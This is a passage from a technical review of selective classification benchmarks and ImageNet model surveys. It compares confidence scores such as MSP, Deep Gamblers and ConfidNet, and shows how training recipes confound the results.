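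The one exception is tests with unknown classes, where Jaeger and colleagues remove the classifier's mistakes on known classes so that the result reflects how well the score separates correct predictions from images of unknown classes. This makes the AURC values hard to interpret. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN added, about 8,500 correct predictions remain beside 26,032 SVHN images. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.409, by the formula in the previous section. MSP's 0.429 is close to that limit, although far above its 0.006 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

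The convolutional networks had the following AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, on shifted images of known classes. The images in the two corrupted columns were artificially damaged, and those in the other columns show new varieties of the classes or come from new sources.

| Confidence score | iWildCam | BREEDS | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
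| MSP | 69.5 | 175 | 143 | 230 | 289 | 93.0 |
| MSP averaged over dropout | 65.9 | 173 | 151 | 217 | 269 | 81.4 |
| ConfidNet | 144 | 176 | 132 | 232 | 290 | 88.8 |
| Deep Gamblers abstention output | 88.8 | 185 | 218 | 376 | 311 | 88.8 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 100 | 179 | 282 | 241 | 327 | 97.5 |

Among these five, the dropout version of MSP has the lowest AURC in every column except Camelyon17. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. They also describe these baselines as best or close to best on every ordinary test set, but this overstates the baselines' performance on Camelyon17, where the convolutional network's AURC was 6.9 with the dropout version of MSP, 5.0 with ConfidNet and 4.1 with the abstention output of Deep Gamblers.

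The methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did best when the unknown images came from an unrelated dataset. Their advantage mostly disappeared when the unknown classes resembled the known ones, and the softmax scores were much better under covariate shift. On new varieties of the CIFAR-100 classes, for example, a vision transformer had an AURC of 158 with the Mahalanobis distance and 70 with MSP.

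Rounding can also make the baseline look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds many of a very confident network's probabilities to exactly 1, so those predictions can no longer be ranked. This happened to 82% of the vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10, where the baseline's AUROC was 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64 bits. For the convolutional network on the same data, rounding barely lowered the AUROC. A benchmark that computes MSP with 32 bits therefore lowers its score most on the most confident networks, and a network's confidence depends partly on its training recipe.

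FD-Shifts provides weaker evidence about architectures. The vision transformer had a better AURC than the convolutional networks on every dataset except iWildCam, mainly because it was more accurate. But the transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet, and Jaeger and colleagues caution that their convolutional networks are too small to represent the best of that type.

### Abstention outputs and the classifiers behind them

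Deep Gamblers shows why a fixed protocol doesn't completely fix the recipe. If $s_y$ is the softmax probability of the true class and $s_a$ that of abstaining, training minimises

$$-\log\left(s_y+\frac{s_a}{o}\right).$$

The setting $o$ controls how much abstaining lowers the network's loss. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and abstention 0.3. The ordinary loss would be 0.69. With $o=2.2$, the loss is only 0.45. With $o=20$, it is 0.66, and training is almost the same as usual.

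Self-adaptive training also changes the labels as part of its training recipe. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* describes a network that first learns from the original labels. After a chosen number of passes through the data, the target for each image becomes a weighted average of its previous target and the network's own prediction. If the network keeps giving the labelled class a low probability, the target for that class shrinks and the loss shifts weight to the abstention output, so a wrong label gradually loses influence on the classifier.

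SelectiveNet trains its selection output to accept a required share of the inputs, and its main loss counts only accepted inputs, weighted by how strongly the network accepts them. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains that a third, auxiliary output exposes the shared part of the network to all training images and keeps it from overfitting to the confident ones. This output influences the classifier during training, although SelectiveNet discards it afterward.

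A network trained in one of these ways also has ordinary class probabilities, so a user can ignore the special output and abstain according to MSP. If this works better, the method's benefit comes from its training, not its abstention mechanism. FD-Shifts includes the comparisons needed to check this for Deep Gamblers. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the convolutional networks on ordinary test images. The two MSP columns average over dropout passes.

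| Dataset | Ordinary loss, MSP | Deep Gamblers loss, MSP | Deep Gamblers loss, abstention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 52.6 | 54.8 | 101 |
| BREEDS | 7.79 | 7.05 | 11.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.93 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.29 | 5.39 |
| SVHN | 4.75 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

When both are scored with MSP, the Deep Gamblers loss gives a lower AURC than the ordinary loss on four of the six datasets. Jaeger and colleagues note this positive effect on the softmax output. For models trained with the Deep Gamblers loss, replacing the abstention output with MSP lowers AURC on five of the six, by a wide margin on iWildCam and CIFAR-100. So the loss can help, but its abstention output is usually worse than MSP for deciding when to abstain. Comparing only the first and last columns would have missed the benefit of the loss on BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

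The last two columns differ in more than the score. The abstention output comes from a single pass without dropout sampling, and Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to choose $o$ separately for each score. On every dataset, they selected a larger $o$ for MSP than for the abstention output, such as 10 versus 2.2 on BREEDS. MSP therefore works best with a network whose training is closer to normal, and the two columns report results from different sets of checkpoints.

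The benefit of the Deep Gamblers loss also depends on the test data. On Camelyon17, the network with this loss and MSP classified 96.5% of test images from the original hospitals correctly, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary loss. On images from a new hospital, its accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 73.6%, and its AURC was worse, at 273 compared with 151. A comparison on the original hospitals alone would therefore have favored the Deep Gamblers loss.

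The same confounding affects MSP and predictive entropy, two scores that need no special training. On CIFAR-100, MSP had a better AURC than entropy (70.2 versus 77.0), but both had an AUROC of 0.874. The difference in AURC comes largely from the classifiers. The network selected on validation data for MSP had no dropout and an accuracy of 75.1%, while the one selected for entropy had dropout and an accuracy of 73.3%.

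The vision transformer on Camelyon17 is a more extreme case. The networks used for plain MSP and dropout-averaged MSP were both 99.6% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals. At the new hospital, the first was 83.4% accurate, with an AURC of 62.5, and the second was 60.5% accurate, with an AURC of 304. Validation had selected dropout and a learning rate three times as high for the second network. The validation images came from the familiar hospitals, so they did not reveal the difference at the new one.

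Such cases are why FD-Shifts reports AURC, which includes the method's effect on accuracy. The ConfidNet paper had used AUROC to show that ConfidNet beat dropout-averaged MSP on CIFAR-100, and FD-Shifts found the same order, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.875. But the dropout network was more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and had a lower AURC, so an operator would choose it. Neither result shows which score ranks errors better on the same predictions.

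### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, by Andrea Pugnana, Lorenzo Perini, Jesse Davis and Salvatore Ruggieri, compares 18 methods under a shared protocol on 20 image and 24 tabular datasets. According to the paper's review, earlier comparisons had used at most ten datasets and seven methods. Two of the 18 methods work only with two classes, so the multiclass comparisons include only 16.

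Many of the 18 entries are variations on a few ideas. They include Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training and SelectiveNet, plus versions of the last two with an extra entropy term in the loss. Four more entries use the networks from self-adaptive training and SelectiveNet but replace the special output with MSP. Others use ensembles (several networks trained from different starting weights), ConfidNet, or one of two methods, REG and SELE, that learn to predict where a classifier will fail.

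For each dataset, Pugnana and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 10% for calibrating the threshold, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained every network for 300 passes over the training data. The image networks used either ResNet-34 or the architecture from the method's original paper, which makes the comparison somewhat less controlled. An automatic search tried 20 settings and selected the one with the highest validation accuracy among those that came within five percentage points of the target coverage.

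Results are relative error rates, which divide the classifier's error rate on the inputs it answers by the error rate of a baseline that always predicts the most common class on those inputs. A value of 0 means the classifier made no errors, and 1 means it did no better than the baseline. The table gives the mean relative error rate for the two best and two worst methods.

| Datasets | Method | 99% target coverage | 70% target coverage |
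|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Ensemble with averaged MSP | 0.485 | 0.365 |
| Two classes | MSP | 0.488 | 0.363 |
| Two classes | REG | 0.544 | 0.529 |
| Two classes | Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 |
| More than two classes | Ensemble with averaged MSP | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| More than two classes | MSP | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| More than two classes | SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| More than two classes | REG | 0.256 | 0.256 |

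Plain MSP again does very well. The figures at 99% coverage are useful for finding recipe effects because, with almost no abstention, they mainly reflect the classifier. REG and SELE are already behind at that coverage. Both train the classifier on half of the training data and use the other half to learn where it fails, which puts them at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their uncertainty estimates. But REG doesn't improve at all between 99% and 70% coverage on multiclass data, so it also ranks examples poorly by uncertainty. The ensemble has the advantage of several trained networks, and part of its lead over MSP is already present at 99% coverage.

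The denominator also makes a method look worse if it abstains mostly on the rarer class. Suppose two methods both make 5% errors on the inputs they answer. If the most common class covers 80% of one method's answers and 90% of the other's, their relative error rates are 0.25 and 0.5. On seven datasets with a minority class of at most 25%, 11 of the 18 methods reduced the minority's share among answered inputs to less than half its normal share at 70% target coverage. SelectiveNet reduced it to 0.375 of the normal share and Deep Gamblers to 0.413. Only the two methods designed for two-class problems kept the classes balanced.

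Pugnana and colleagues tested whether the differences between methods were statistically significant. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each test set, ranked the methods on each sample, and used Friedman's test followed by the Nemenyi test, which finds how far apart two average ranks must be to count as different. The test could not separate the top 8 to 14 methods, depending on coverage and type of problem. The ensemble with averaged MSP had the best average rank in every case.

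A tie in this test doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The test also misses some of the variation due to chance, because the bootstrap resamples the test inputs but keeps the same trained network. Training with another seed or data split could change the order again. The safest conclusion is that there is little reason in these data to prefer most of the special methods to MSP.

The ranking of methods changes when the operator fixes the risk instead of the coverage. Pugnana and colleagues ran Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search on 16 methods, with target risks ranging from the error rate of always predicting the most common class down to a tenth of that rate. At the strictest target, SCROSS had the highest mean coverage, 55.8%, compared with 48.1% for the ensemble. SCROSS also uses MSP but computes it by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the data and scoring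 the part left out. It can therefore calibrate the threshold on all the available data without setting some aside. The gain probably comes from how SCROSS uses the data, since the confidence score is the same.

### ImageNet and adversarial training

Many of the datasets above are small by current standards, but Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and averaged three runs. Their benchmark demonstrates *probly*, a software package that can turn an existing model into one with uncertainty estimates, on several tasks. For selective prediction, the metric is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of rejected inputs. This is essentially one minus AURC, so higher is better and the classifier's accuracy affects the score.

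A single ordinary network was again highly competitive. The methods that beat it included some that represent uncertainty as a distribution over class probabilities and some that use a credal set, which is a set of possible probability distributions. Hofman and colleagues infer that the choice between these representations matters less than how the underlying ensemble is built. Evidential methods, in which one network directly outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities, consistently did worse than the ordinary network.

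The ordinary network did less well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the unfamiliar images were textures or species photographs, ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed it, while the evidential methods were among the worst. However, Hofman and colleagues ranked inputs by total uncertainty for selective prediction, but for unfamiliar inputs they used epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A method's change in rank between the tasks can therefore come from the score as well as the task.

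Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model chooses which images people should label next, and they included a control that would be useful in selective classification. On CIFAR-10, ensembles beat a single network that selected the images it was least sure about. Ensembles given randomly chosen images matched that network, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

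*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) benchmarks adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Several such methods raised accuracy on attacked images but made the ranking of errors worse, so more confident mistakes got past the threshold. The benchmark fixes the architecture and the type of attack, and on CIFAR-10 it averages each method's result over four augmentations and three seeds. This reduces the chance that a method wins because one augmentation happens to suit it.

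The best method in that benchmark was the team's own evidential method. This result doesn't directly contradict *probly*, because the data, architecture and training loss all differ. But a poor result for evidential methods under one protocol may not hold under another. Researchers may also be better at tuning a method they designed.

### Tuning, seeds and the choice of recipe

Equal tuning is difficult even for a neutral team. For MSP on the convolutional networks, FD-Shifts used validation only to decide whether to use dropout. For Deep Gamblers, it also used validation to choose among at least four values of $o$, and seven on CIFAR-100. The extra search should favour Deep Gamblers, which makes the strong results of MSP more convincing. Pugnana and colleagues gave each search 20 trials, which cover the options less thoroughly when a method has more settings. They also reused MSP's settings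 for the ensembles, and each special method's settings for its MSP version. This makes the effect of the score easier to isolate, but the settings may not be the best for the new score.

Random variation between training runs can be larger than the differences between methods. Jaeger and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and measured how well two scores detected images from CIFAR-10. Over five runs, the mean AUROC was 0.911 for the Mahalanobis distance, with a standard deviation of 0.079, and 0.890 for MSP, with a standard deviation of 0.050. The best Mahalanobis run reached 0.952, close to the 0.955 in the original publication, which did not report the number of runs.

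Small test sets add to the problem when networks are very accurate. The vision transformer in FD-Shifts made about 110 errors on the 9,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and its AURC depends entirely on where those errors fall in the ranking. The convolutional network has only two runs on BREEDS, so its AURCs of 8.19 for MSP, 8.21 for entropy and 8.30 for ConfidNet are too close to rank the three methods.

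Holding the recipe fixed also doesn't make it neutral. FD-Shifts left out label smoothing and ensembling when it tested the largest logit, although the researchers who proposed this score had used both in their improved recipe. On SVHN with unknown digit classes, the AUROC values were:

| Training | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original basic recipe | 0.886 | not given |
| FD-Shifts recipe | 0.940 | 0.943 |
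| Original improved recipe | 0.960 | 0.971 |

The improved recipe added 7.4 points for MSP. Switching from MSP to the largest logit added 0.3 points with the FD-Shifts recipe and 1.1 points with the improved one. The recipe mattered more than the score, and it may also have affected how much the score could add. The architectures also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one ingredient. Including label smoothing would also have affected the comparison, since Xia and colleagues found that it degrades selective classification. Training every method with several recipes keeps a protocol from depending on one such decision, but it multiplies the number of training runs.

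### Checkpoints from benchmarks

Jaeger and colleagues released the trained FD-Shifts models with their code, so other researchers can test a new post-hoc score without repeating the training and compare it with the published scores on identical predictions. Traub and colleagues used this benchmark to compare AURC and AUGRC. Pugnana and colleagues released their code and datasets, which others can use to repeat the training.

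Reusing the FD-Shifts models requires some care, because the collection contains several networks for each dataset, selected for different scores. If someone tests a new score on the network selected for entropy and compares the result with the published value for MSP, the difference in dropout between the two networks again affects the comparison.

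## Surveys of publicly released ImageNet classifiers

Training every method under one protocol takes a lot of compute, so the benchmarks above cover only a few architectures. In a survey, researchers instead download hundreds of trained checkpoints, run them all on the same test images, compute the same scores and look for patterns. This takes little compute. In *Pandora's Regret* (2026), extracting image features from about 600 checkpoints and training a small classifier on each set of features took about a day on a single GPU. However, the researchers cannot control how other people trained the checkpoints.

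### timm and torchvision

Most surveys draw on two collections, timm (PyTorch Image Models) and the much smaller torchvision, both built on the PyTorch programming library. Ross Wightman started timm in 2019 and still maintains it, and Hugging Face hosts its weights. The latest timm release listed on PyPI is 1.0.31, dated November 3, 2026. PyTorch's developers maintain torchvision.

In May 2023, Hugging Face's *timm documentation* reported 1,163 sets of weights in timm. The collection has since grown, and in 2026 *Pandora's Regret* found 601 models that accept images of 224 × 224 pixels and have at most 50 million parameters, which excludes large networks. Some entries, such as the DINOv2 weights, only turn an image into features and need a classification layer before a survey can include them.

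According to Hugging Face's *Model Summaries*, the original researchers released some of the weights, Wightman converted others from another programming framework, and he trained the rest himself with timm's script. Some of the original researchers used private datasets, including Google's for its Noisy Student models and Facebook's for several ResNets, so outsiders, including Wightman, cannot repeat that training.

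People mostly chose these weights for top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Hugging Face's *Results* page lists models by top-1 and top-5 accuracy, and several of timm's featured collections have titles such as "Fastest timm models > 80% Top-1 ImageNet-1k". A checkpoint can therefore be included in the collection even if its confidence scores do a poor job of ranking mistakes below correct predictions.

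### 523 models and one confidence score

Galil and colleagues ran the largest survey of ordinary selective classification on ImageNet, testing 523 models from timm 0.4.12 and torchvision 0.10. They used MSP as the main confidence score. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

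AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. ViT-L/16-384, a large vision transformer (ViT) that splits 384-pixel images into patches 16 pixels wide, had the highest AUROC, 0.885. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the model that never reaches 95% accuracy with MSP, had the lowest. One ViT was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident, and 95% accurate at 80% coverage. Only ViTs achieved 99% accuracy at more than 30% coverage, often with lower overall accuracy than other models with similar coverage.

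Eighteen ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k also beat Plex L, a large modified ViT pretrained on four billion images and designed partly to produce good uncertainty estimates. Plex L's reported AUROC is 0.877. Two of the eighteen are small models, with 22 and 36 million parameters.

The strong ViT results came from 31 checkpoints trained with a few recipes. Another 26 ViT checkpoints, trained with other recipes such as DeiT's and torchvision's, did not stand out. Galil and colleagues compared the recipes item by item and could not identify the ingredient responsible.

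Using MSP as the confidence score also affects how the models rank. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one constant before the softmax, raised AUROC for most models. Galil and colleagues fitted the constant on 5,000 validation images and tested on the other 45,000. The best families still ranked highest, but the worst models closed most of their gap to the middle-ranked models. EfficientNet-V2-XL also ranked last partly because of MSP, since Cattelan and Silva improved its results substantially with another score.

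### Monte Carlo dropout in the survey

Galil and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, the method of averaging over dropout passes that FD-Shifts included. They used 30 passes on eleven convolutional models from torchvision (three MobileNets and eight VGG networks). AUROC fell for all eleven, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 0.869 to 0.861 for MobileNetV3 Large, and from 0.862 to 0.839 for VGG11 without batch normalisation.

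This may not contradict the good results of dropout-averaged MSP in FD-Shifts, because the survey both added dropout passes and replaced MSP with the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so the loss may come from the entropy. FD-Shifts also used dropout during training and tuned its use on validation data, while the survey had to take the networks as they were. The survey's result is a good reason not to combine dropout passes with entropy on a downloaded VGG or MobileNet, but it provides no information about ViTs.

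### Correlations that change sign

Across all 523 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is near zero, but this combines families with opposite trends, so Galil and colleagues also calculated it within each family. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the larger families. For calibration, a positive value means that more accurate models tend to have a lower ECE.

| Family | Models | AUROC and accuracy | AUROC and number of parameters | Calibration and accuracy |
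|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | 0.16 | −0.22 |
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.84 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| ViT, other recipes | 26 | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| XCiT, no distillation | 28 | −0.68 | −0.79 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distillation | 28 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.63 | −0.45 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | 0.77 | −0.90 |

Among ViTs from the successful group, more accurate models are better at assigning higher confidence to correct predictions than to mistakes. Among XCiTs (another type of transformer) trained without distillation, more accurate models are worse at this but better calibrated. In DLA, a convolutional family, more accurate models are better at separating correct predictions from mistakes but worse calibrated.

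Galil and colleagues conclude that the correlations depend on the architecture, and that extra size helps some architectures and hurts others. The XCiT rows suggest that training matters too, since the architecture is the same in both but the correlation with accuracy is −0.68 without distillation and 0.60 with it. However, the distilled models also vary in input size, which has a correlation of 0.51 with their AUROC, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The survey gives no input-size correlation for the undistilled models, probably because they all take images of the same size.

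The correlations for small families are much less reliable. Six of the families have only four models each. Even if accuracy and AUROC were unrelated, ranking four models by accuracy would give the same order as ranking them by AUROC, or the exact reverse, one time in twelve. The models within a family are also not independent, since one team often trains several sizes with a single recipe. A strong correlation may then reflect how that recipe behaves as networks grow, and a different recipe could give a different trend.

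### Matched pairs and distillation

To better isolate the effect of each training method, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints meant to differ only in that method. The methods were distillation, adversarial training, pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and training that adds unlabelled or loosely labelled images.

Distillation raised AUROC in almost every pair, with a larger median gain than any other training method, and it also improved ECE the most. Students often did better than their teachers on both measures, so distillation did not require a teacher with good confidence scores. When a model served as its own teacher, usually only one of the two measures improved.

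The near-uniform direction of the effect makes chance an unlikely explanation, even though each checkpoint is a single training run. What exactly the pairs have in common is less clear, because Galil and colleagues count three different procedures as distillation:

- Ordinary distillation, in which a new network learns from a separate teacher.
- Pruning with distillation, in which a network loses some of its parts and then learns from its original, complete version.
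- A pretraining method on ImageNet-21k that includes distillation.

Pruning also changes the network, so comparing a pruned model with its original does not isolate the effect of distillation. Galil and colleagues also tested networks pruned without distillation and found no improvement, which makes it more likely that the distillation was responsible.

The additional data could also explain the third procedure's results. Galil and colleagues reject this explanation because, in their pretraining pairs, ImageNet-21k improved ECE only slightly and lowered AUROC. But in eight of those pairs the loss, label smoothing and augmentation also changed, which could have hidden a benefit of pretraining. Ordinary distillation therefore has the best support, while the effect of pretraining is still uncertain.

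The survey does not explain why distillation should help. Galil and colleagues leave that as an open question.

### A companion survey on unknown classes

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 models from the same versions of timm and torchvision on images that belong to none of the known classes. Here AUROC is the chance that a model assigns higher confidence to an image from a known class than to one from an unknown class, whether or not it classifies the known image correctly.

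An existing test set of unknown classes, ImageNet-O, has the same bias as ImageNet-A: its makers selected images that fooled a ResNet-50, and all the other models in the survey did better on it than ResNet-50 did. Galil and colleagues therefore built a separate test for every model:

1. They started from the roughly 20,000 other classes of ImageNet-21k and removed those that overlap with the 1,000 known classes. "Bear" had to go, for example, because "brown bear" is a known class, and so did "pool table", because pictures of pool balls usually show one.
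2. For each remaining class, they averaged the model's confidence on 150 images. A high average means that the model tends to mistake the class for something it knows.
3. They sorted the classes by this average and took eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
4. They measured AUROC on 50 other images from each class.

Because each model gets its own test, two models at the same level may be tested on different images. Galil and colleagues argue that they can still be compared at level 10. If model A does better on its own hardest classes than model B does on B's hardest classes, then A also does better than B on B's hardest classes, because A must do at least as well on those as on its own hardest. The argument is only approximately right, because the procedure sorts classes by average confidence, and the group with the highest average confidence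 need not have the lowest AUROC. A mirrored argument works for level 0, but there is none for the levels in between.

A subset of ViTs again did best, and ViT-L/32-384 was first at every level. Accuracy predicted performance on unknown classes fairly well, although it had not predicted how well models rank their own mistakes. The table gives the Spearman correlations with AUROC on unknown classes.

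| Property of the model | All models | Most accurate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 to 0.73 (levels 0 to 8) | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| AUROC for its mistakes on known classes | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Someone choosing among the most accurate models would therefore learn more from how well each model's confidence scores rank its ordinary mistakes below its correct predictions than from small differences in accuracy.

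The models ranked similarly at neighbouring levels, and Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough to choose a model. The hardest level is an exception, since its ranking correlated at only 0.58 with the ranking at level 5 and 0.38 with the ranking at level 0. A user who expects very deceptive images should therefore test on such images.

CLIP, which was trained on captions, can classify ImageNet photographs without the ImageNet labels by comparing each image with the names of the classes. Its best version had a higher mean AUROC than 96% of the other models, but was below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that it did worse there because the classes have similar names. For example, "viceroy butterfly" resembles "monarch butterfly" in text as well as in appearance. They also compared three ResNet-50s, one trained with CLIP, one with torchvision's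 recipe, and one with a method that uses additional unlabelled images. The CLIP model was ahead up to level 6 and behind after that. The three networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from training, though both the data and the method changed.

In the matched pairs, distillation was the most helpful training method at most levels above 3, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at the easier levels. But the unknown classes come from ImageNet-21k itself, so a pretrained model has already learned to recognise many of them and has probably seen the test images. The benefit of pretraining might be smaller for classes that are new to the model. This earlier exposure could also have helped many of the leading ViTs, but it can't fully explain their performance, because some of the strong ViTs had no pretraining.

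Dropout, which had lowered AUROC for ordinary mistakes, improved the detection of unknown classes, especially at the easier levels. This time Galil and colleagues also tested entropy without dropout and found that it kept most of the gain, with the 30 dropout passes adding only a little. The best confidence score also varied between models. Using the largest logit instead of MSP worsened detection for most models but improved it by 10.6% for ViT-L/32-384.

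### What later surveys add

Both surveys cover models available by about 2022. Since then, timm has added many new families, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, so the 2023 results cannot show whether ViTs from that time would still lead.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, examined more than 1,000 ImageNet models on a modified task. Instead of abstaining completely, the classifier can give a less specific answer. In one example, a ViT wrongly labels a photograph "golden retriever" with a confidence of 0.29. If the threshold is higher than that, the method moves up the tree of classes, adding up the probabilities of all the classes under each broader category, until the total is high enough. The broader answer is correct. An answer that covers $n$ of the 1,000 classes counts as a coverage of

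$$1-\frac{\ln n}{\ln 1000},$$

so naming a single class counts as 1, a category of ten classes as two thirds, and a category that includes everything as 0.

Distillation helped on this task too, as did CLIP training and pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The pretraining result differs from the 2023 survey's, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Goren and colleagues measured the area under a hierarchical risk-coverage curve, which improves when a model becomes more accurate, while the earlier result was for AUROC. Pretraining could raise accuracy without improving the ranking of mistakes.

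In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 models on nine qualities, including accuracy, robustness and calibration. They did not measure selective risk or the ranking of mistakes. For each question, they kept only models available in every version under comparison, allowing minor differences. Models trained on ImageNet-21k were more accurate and better calibrated than those trained on ImageNet alone. This agrees with the slight improvement in ECE that Galil and colleagues found.

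Hesse and colleagues also compared ordinary models with models that first learned from unlabelled images and then had the whole network fine-tuned on ImageNet. The second group was better on most qualities, though not on calibration. Hesse and colleagues think this is probably because such training usually uses more data. If so, the comparison reflects the amount of data at least as much as the training method.

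### Choosing a model and explaining its results

A survey is well suited to choosing a model. A user who needs 99% accuracy on photographs like ImageNet's, and who can only use released weights with MSP, can look up which checkpoint answers the most images at that accuracy without needing to know why. The user should still test a few leading candidates on their own images, because developers often compare recipes on the ImageNet validation set, which may make the results there somewhat optimistic. Using another confidence score could also change the order.

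Explaining why the chosen model is better is much harder, because checkpoints can differ in architecture, data and training recipe all at once. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) lists the training details of several timm models. The ConvNeXt-Tiny checkpoint was trained on ImageNet alone for 300 epochs, with the AdamW optimiser and 224-pixel images. The EfficientNet-B5 checkpoint also used Google's private JFT-300M dataset, and was trained for 350 epochs with the RMSProp optimiser and 456-pixel images. If one checkpoint's uncertainty estimates are better at ranking its errors above its correct predictions, any of these differences could be the cause.

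With enough models, a researcher might try to separate the factors statistically. This requires a reliable record of each recipe, but timm has no central one, so the details in that list came from papers, code repositories, model descriptions and timm's source code. It also requires models that combine the factors in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) covers 54 models with nine types of architecture and six pretraining setups, some with two or three stages of training on different datasets. If a setup exists for only one architecture, no statistical method can separate the setup's effect from the architecture's.

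*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) cautions that a varied pool of checkpoints is not a random sample of classifiers, and does not separate the effect of architecture from those of pretraining, scale or image resolution. Adding more models does not solve this by itself. *Pandora's Regret* removes one source of variation by freezing each network and training a new final layer with the same settings across networks, but the frozen layers still reflect their original training recipes.

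The surveys show that the ViT architecture is not enough for good selective classification, since many ViTs were unremarkable at it. Some of the best ViTs had no pretraining on a large dataset, so that is not necessary either. The differences among ViTs must come at least partly from their training.

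## The training recipes behind the released models

Identifying what makes the best ViTs better requires accurate records of each training run. Those records are scattered across papers, code repositories and release notes, and some conflict.

### The recipes side by side

torchvision has unusually complete records. PyTorch's *Image classification reference training scripts* list the commands behind most of its models, and PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) explains how its developers arrived at the newer ResNet-50 weights. The table adds the longest recipe of Wightman and colleagues, whose weights are in timm. None of these checkpoints had any pretraining.

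| Checkpoint | Epochs | Loss | Label smoothing | Mixup | CutMix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older torchvision weights | 90 | cross-entropy | none | none | none | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, newer torchvision weights | 600 | cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, timm ("ResNet strikes back") | 600 | binary cross-entropy | yes | yes | yes | 80.4% |
| EfficientNet-V2-S, torchvision | 600 | cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 84.2% |
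| ConvNeXt-Tiny, torchvision | 600 | cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 82.5% |
| Swin-T, torchvision | 300 | cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 81.5% |
| ViT-B/16, torchvision | 300 | cross-entropy | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 81.1% |

The accuracies of EfficientNet-V2-S, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-T come from Cattelan and Silva, who measured them on 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 comes from PyTorch.

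The Mixup and CutMix values in the table control how evenly two images are mixed. The training script draws one image's share from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to the table value. At 1.0, all shares are equally likely, and the smaller share averages 25%. That average is about 23% at 0.8 but only about 10% at 0.2, where most draws fall close to 0 or 1. Mixup therefore softens Swin-T's labels much more than ConvNeXt-Tiny's.

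The older ResNet-50 was trained without label smoothing, Mixup or CutMix, and the other six checkpoints were trained with all three, so the table cannot separate their effects.

Label smoothing is also common outside torchvision. Xia and colleagues found it in specific lines of the original code for EfficientNet, EfficientNet-V2, DeiT, ConvNeXt and both versions of Swin, although the EfficientNet and EfficientNet-V2 papers do not mention it. They say these models seem to underperform at selective classification in the surveys. However, they did not search every recipe, and they do not report how many models perform well despite label smoothing or badly without it. Their audit makes label smoothing a plausible cause of the underperformance, but their controlled training runs are stronger evidence.

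### From the older ResNet-50 to the newer one

PyTorch breaks down the improvement from 76.13% to 80.86% into twelve steps, each added on top of the previous ones.

| Change | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Larger batches and a new learning-rate schedule | 0.36 |
| TrivialAugment, which applies one random distortion to each image | 0.31 |
| 600 epochs | 1.80 |
| Random erasing of small image regions | 0.19 |
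| Label smoothing | 0.32 |
| Mixup | 0.12 |
| CutMix | 0.28 |
| Tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights | 0.53 |
| Smaller training images | 0.16 |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | 0.25 |
| Resizing test images differently | 0.22 |
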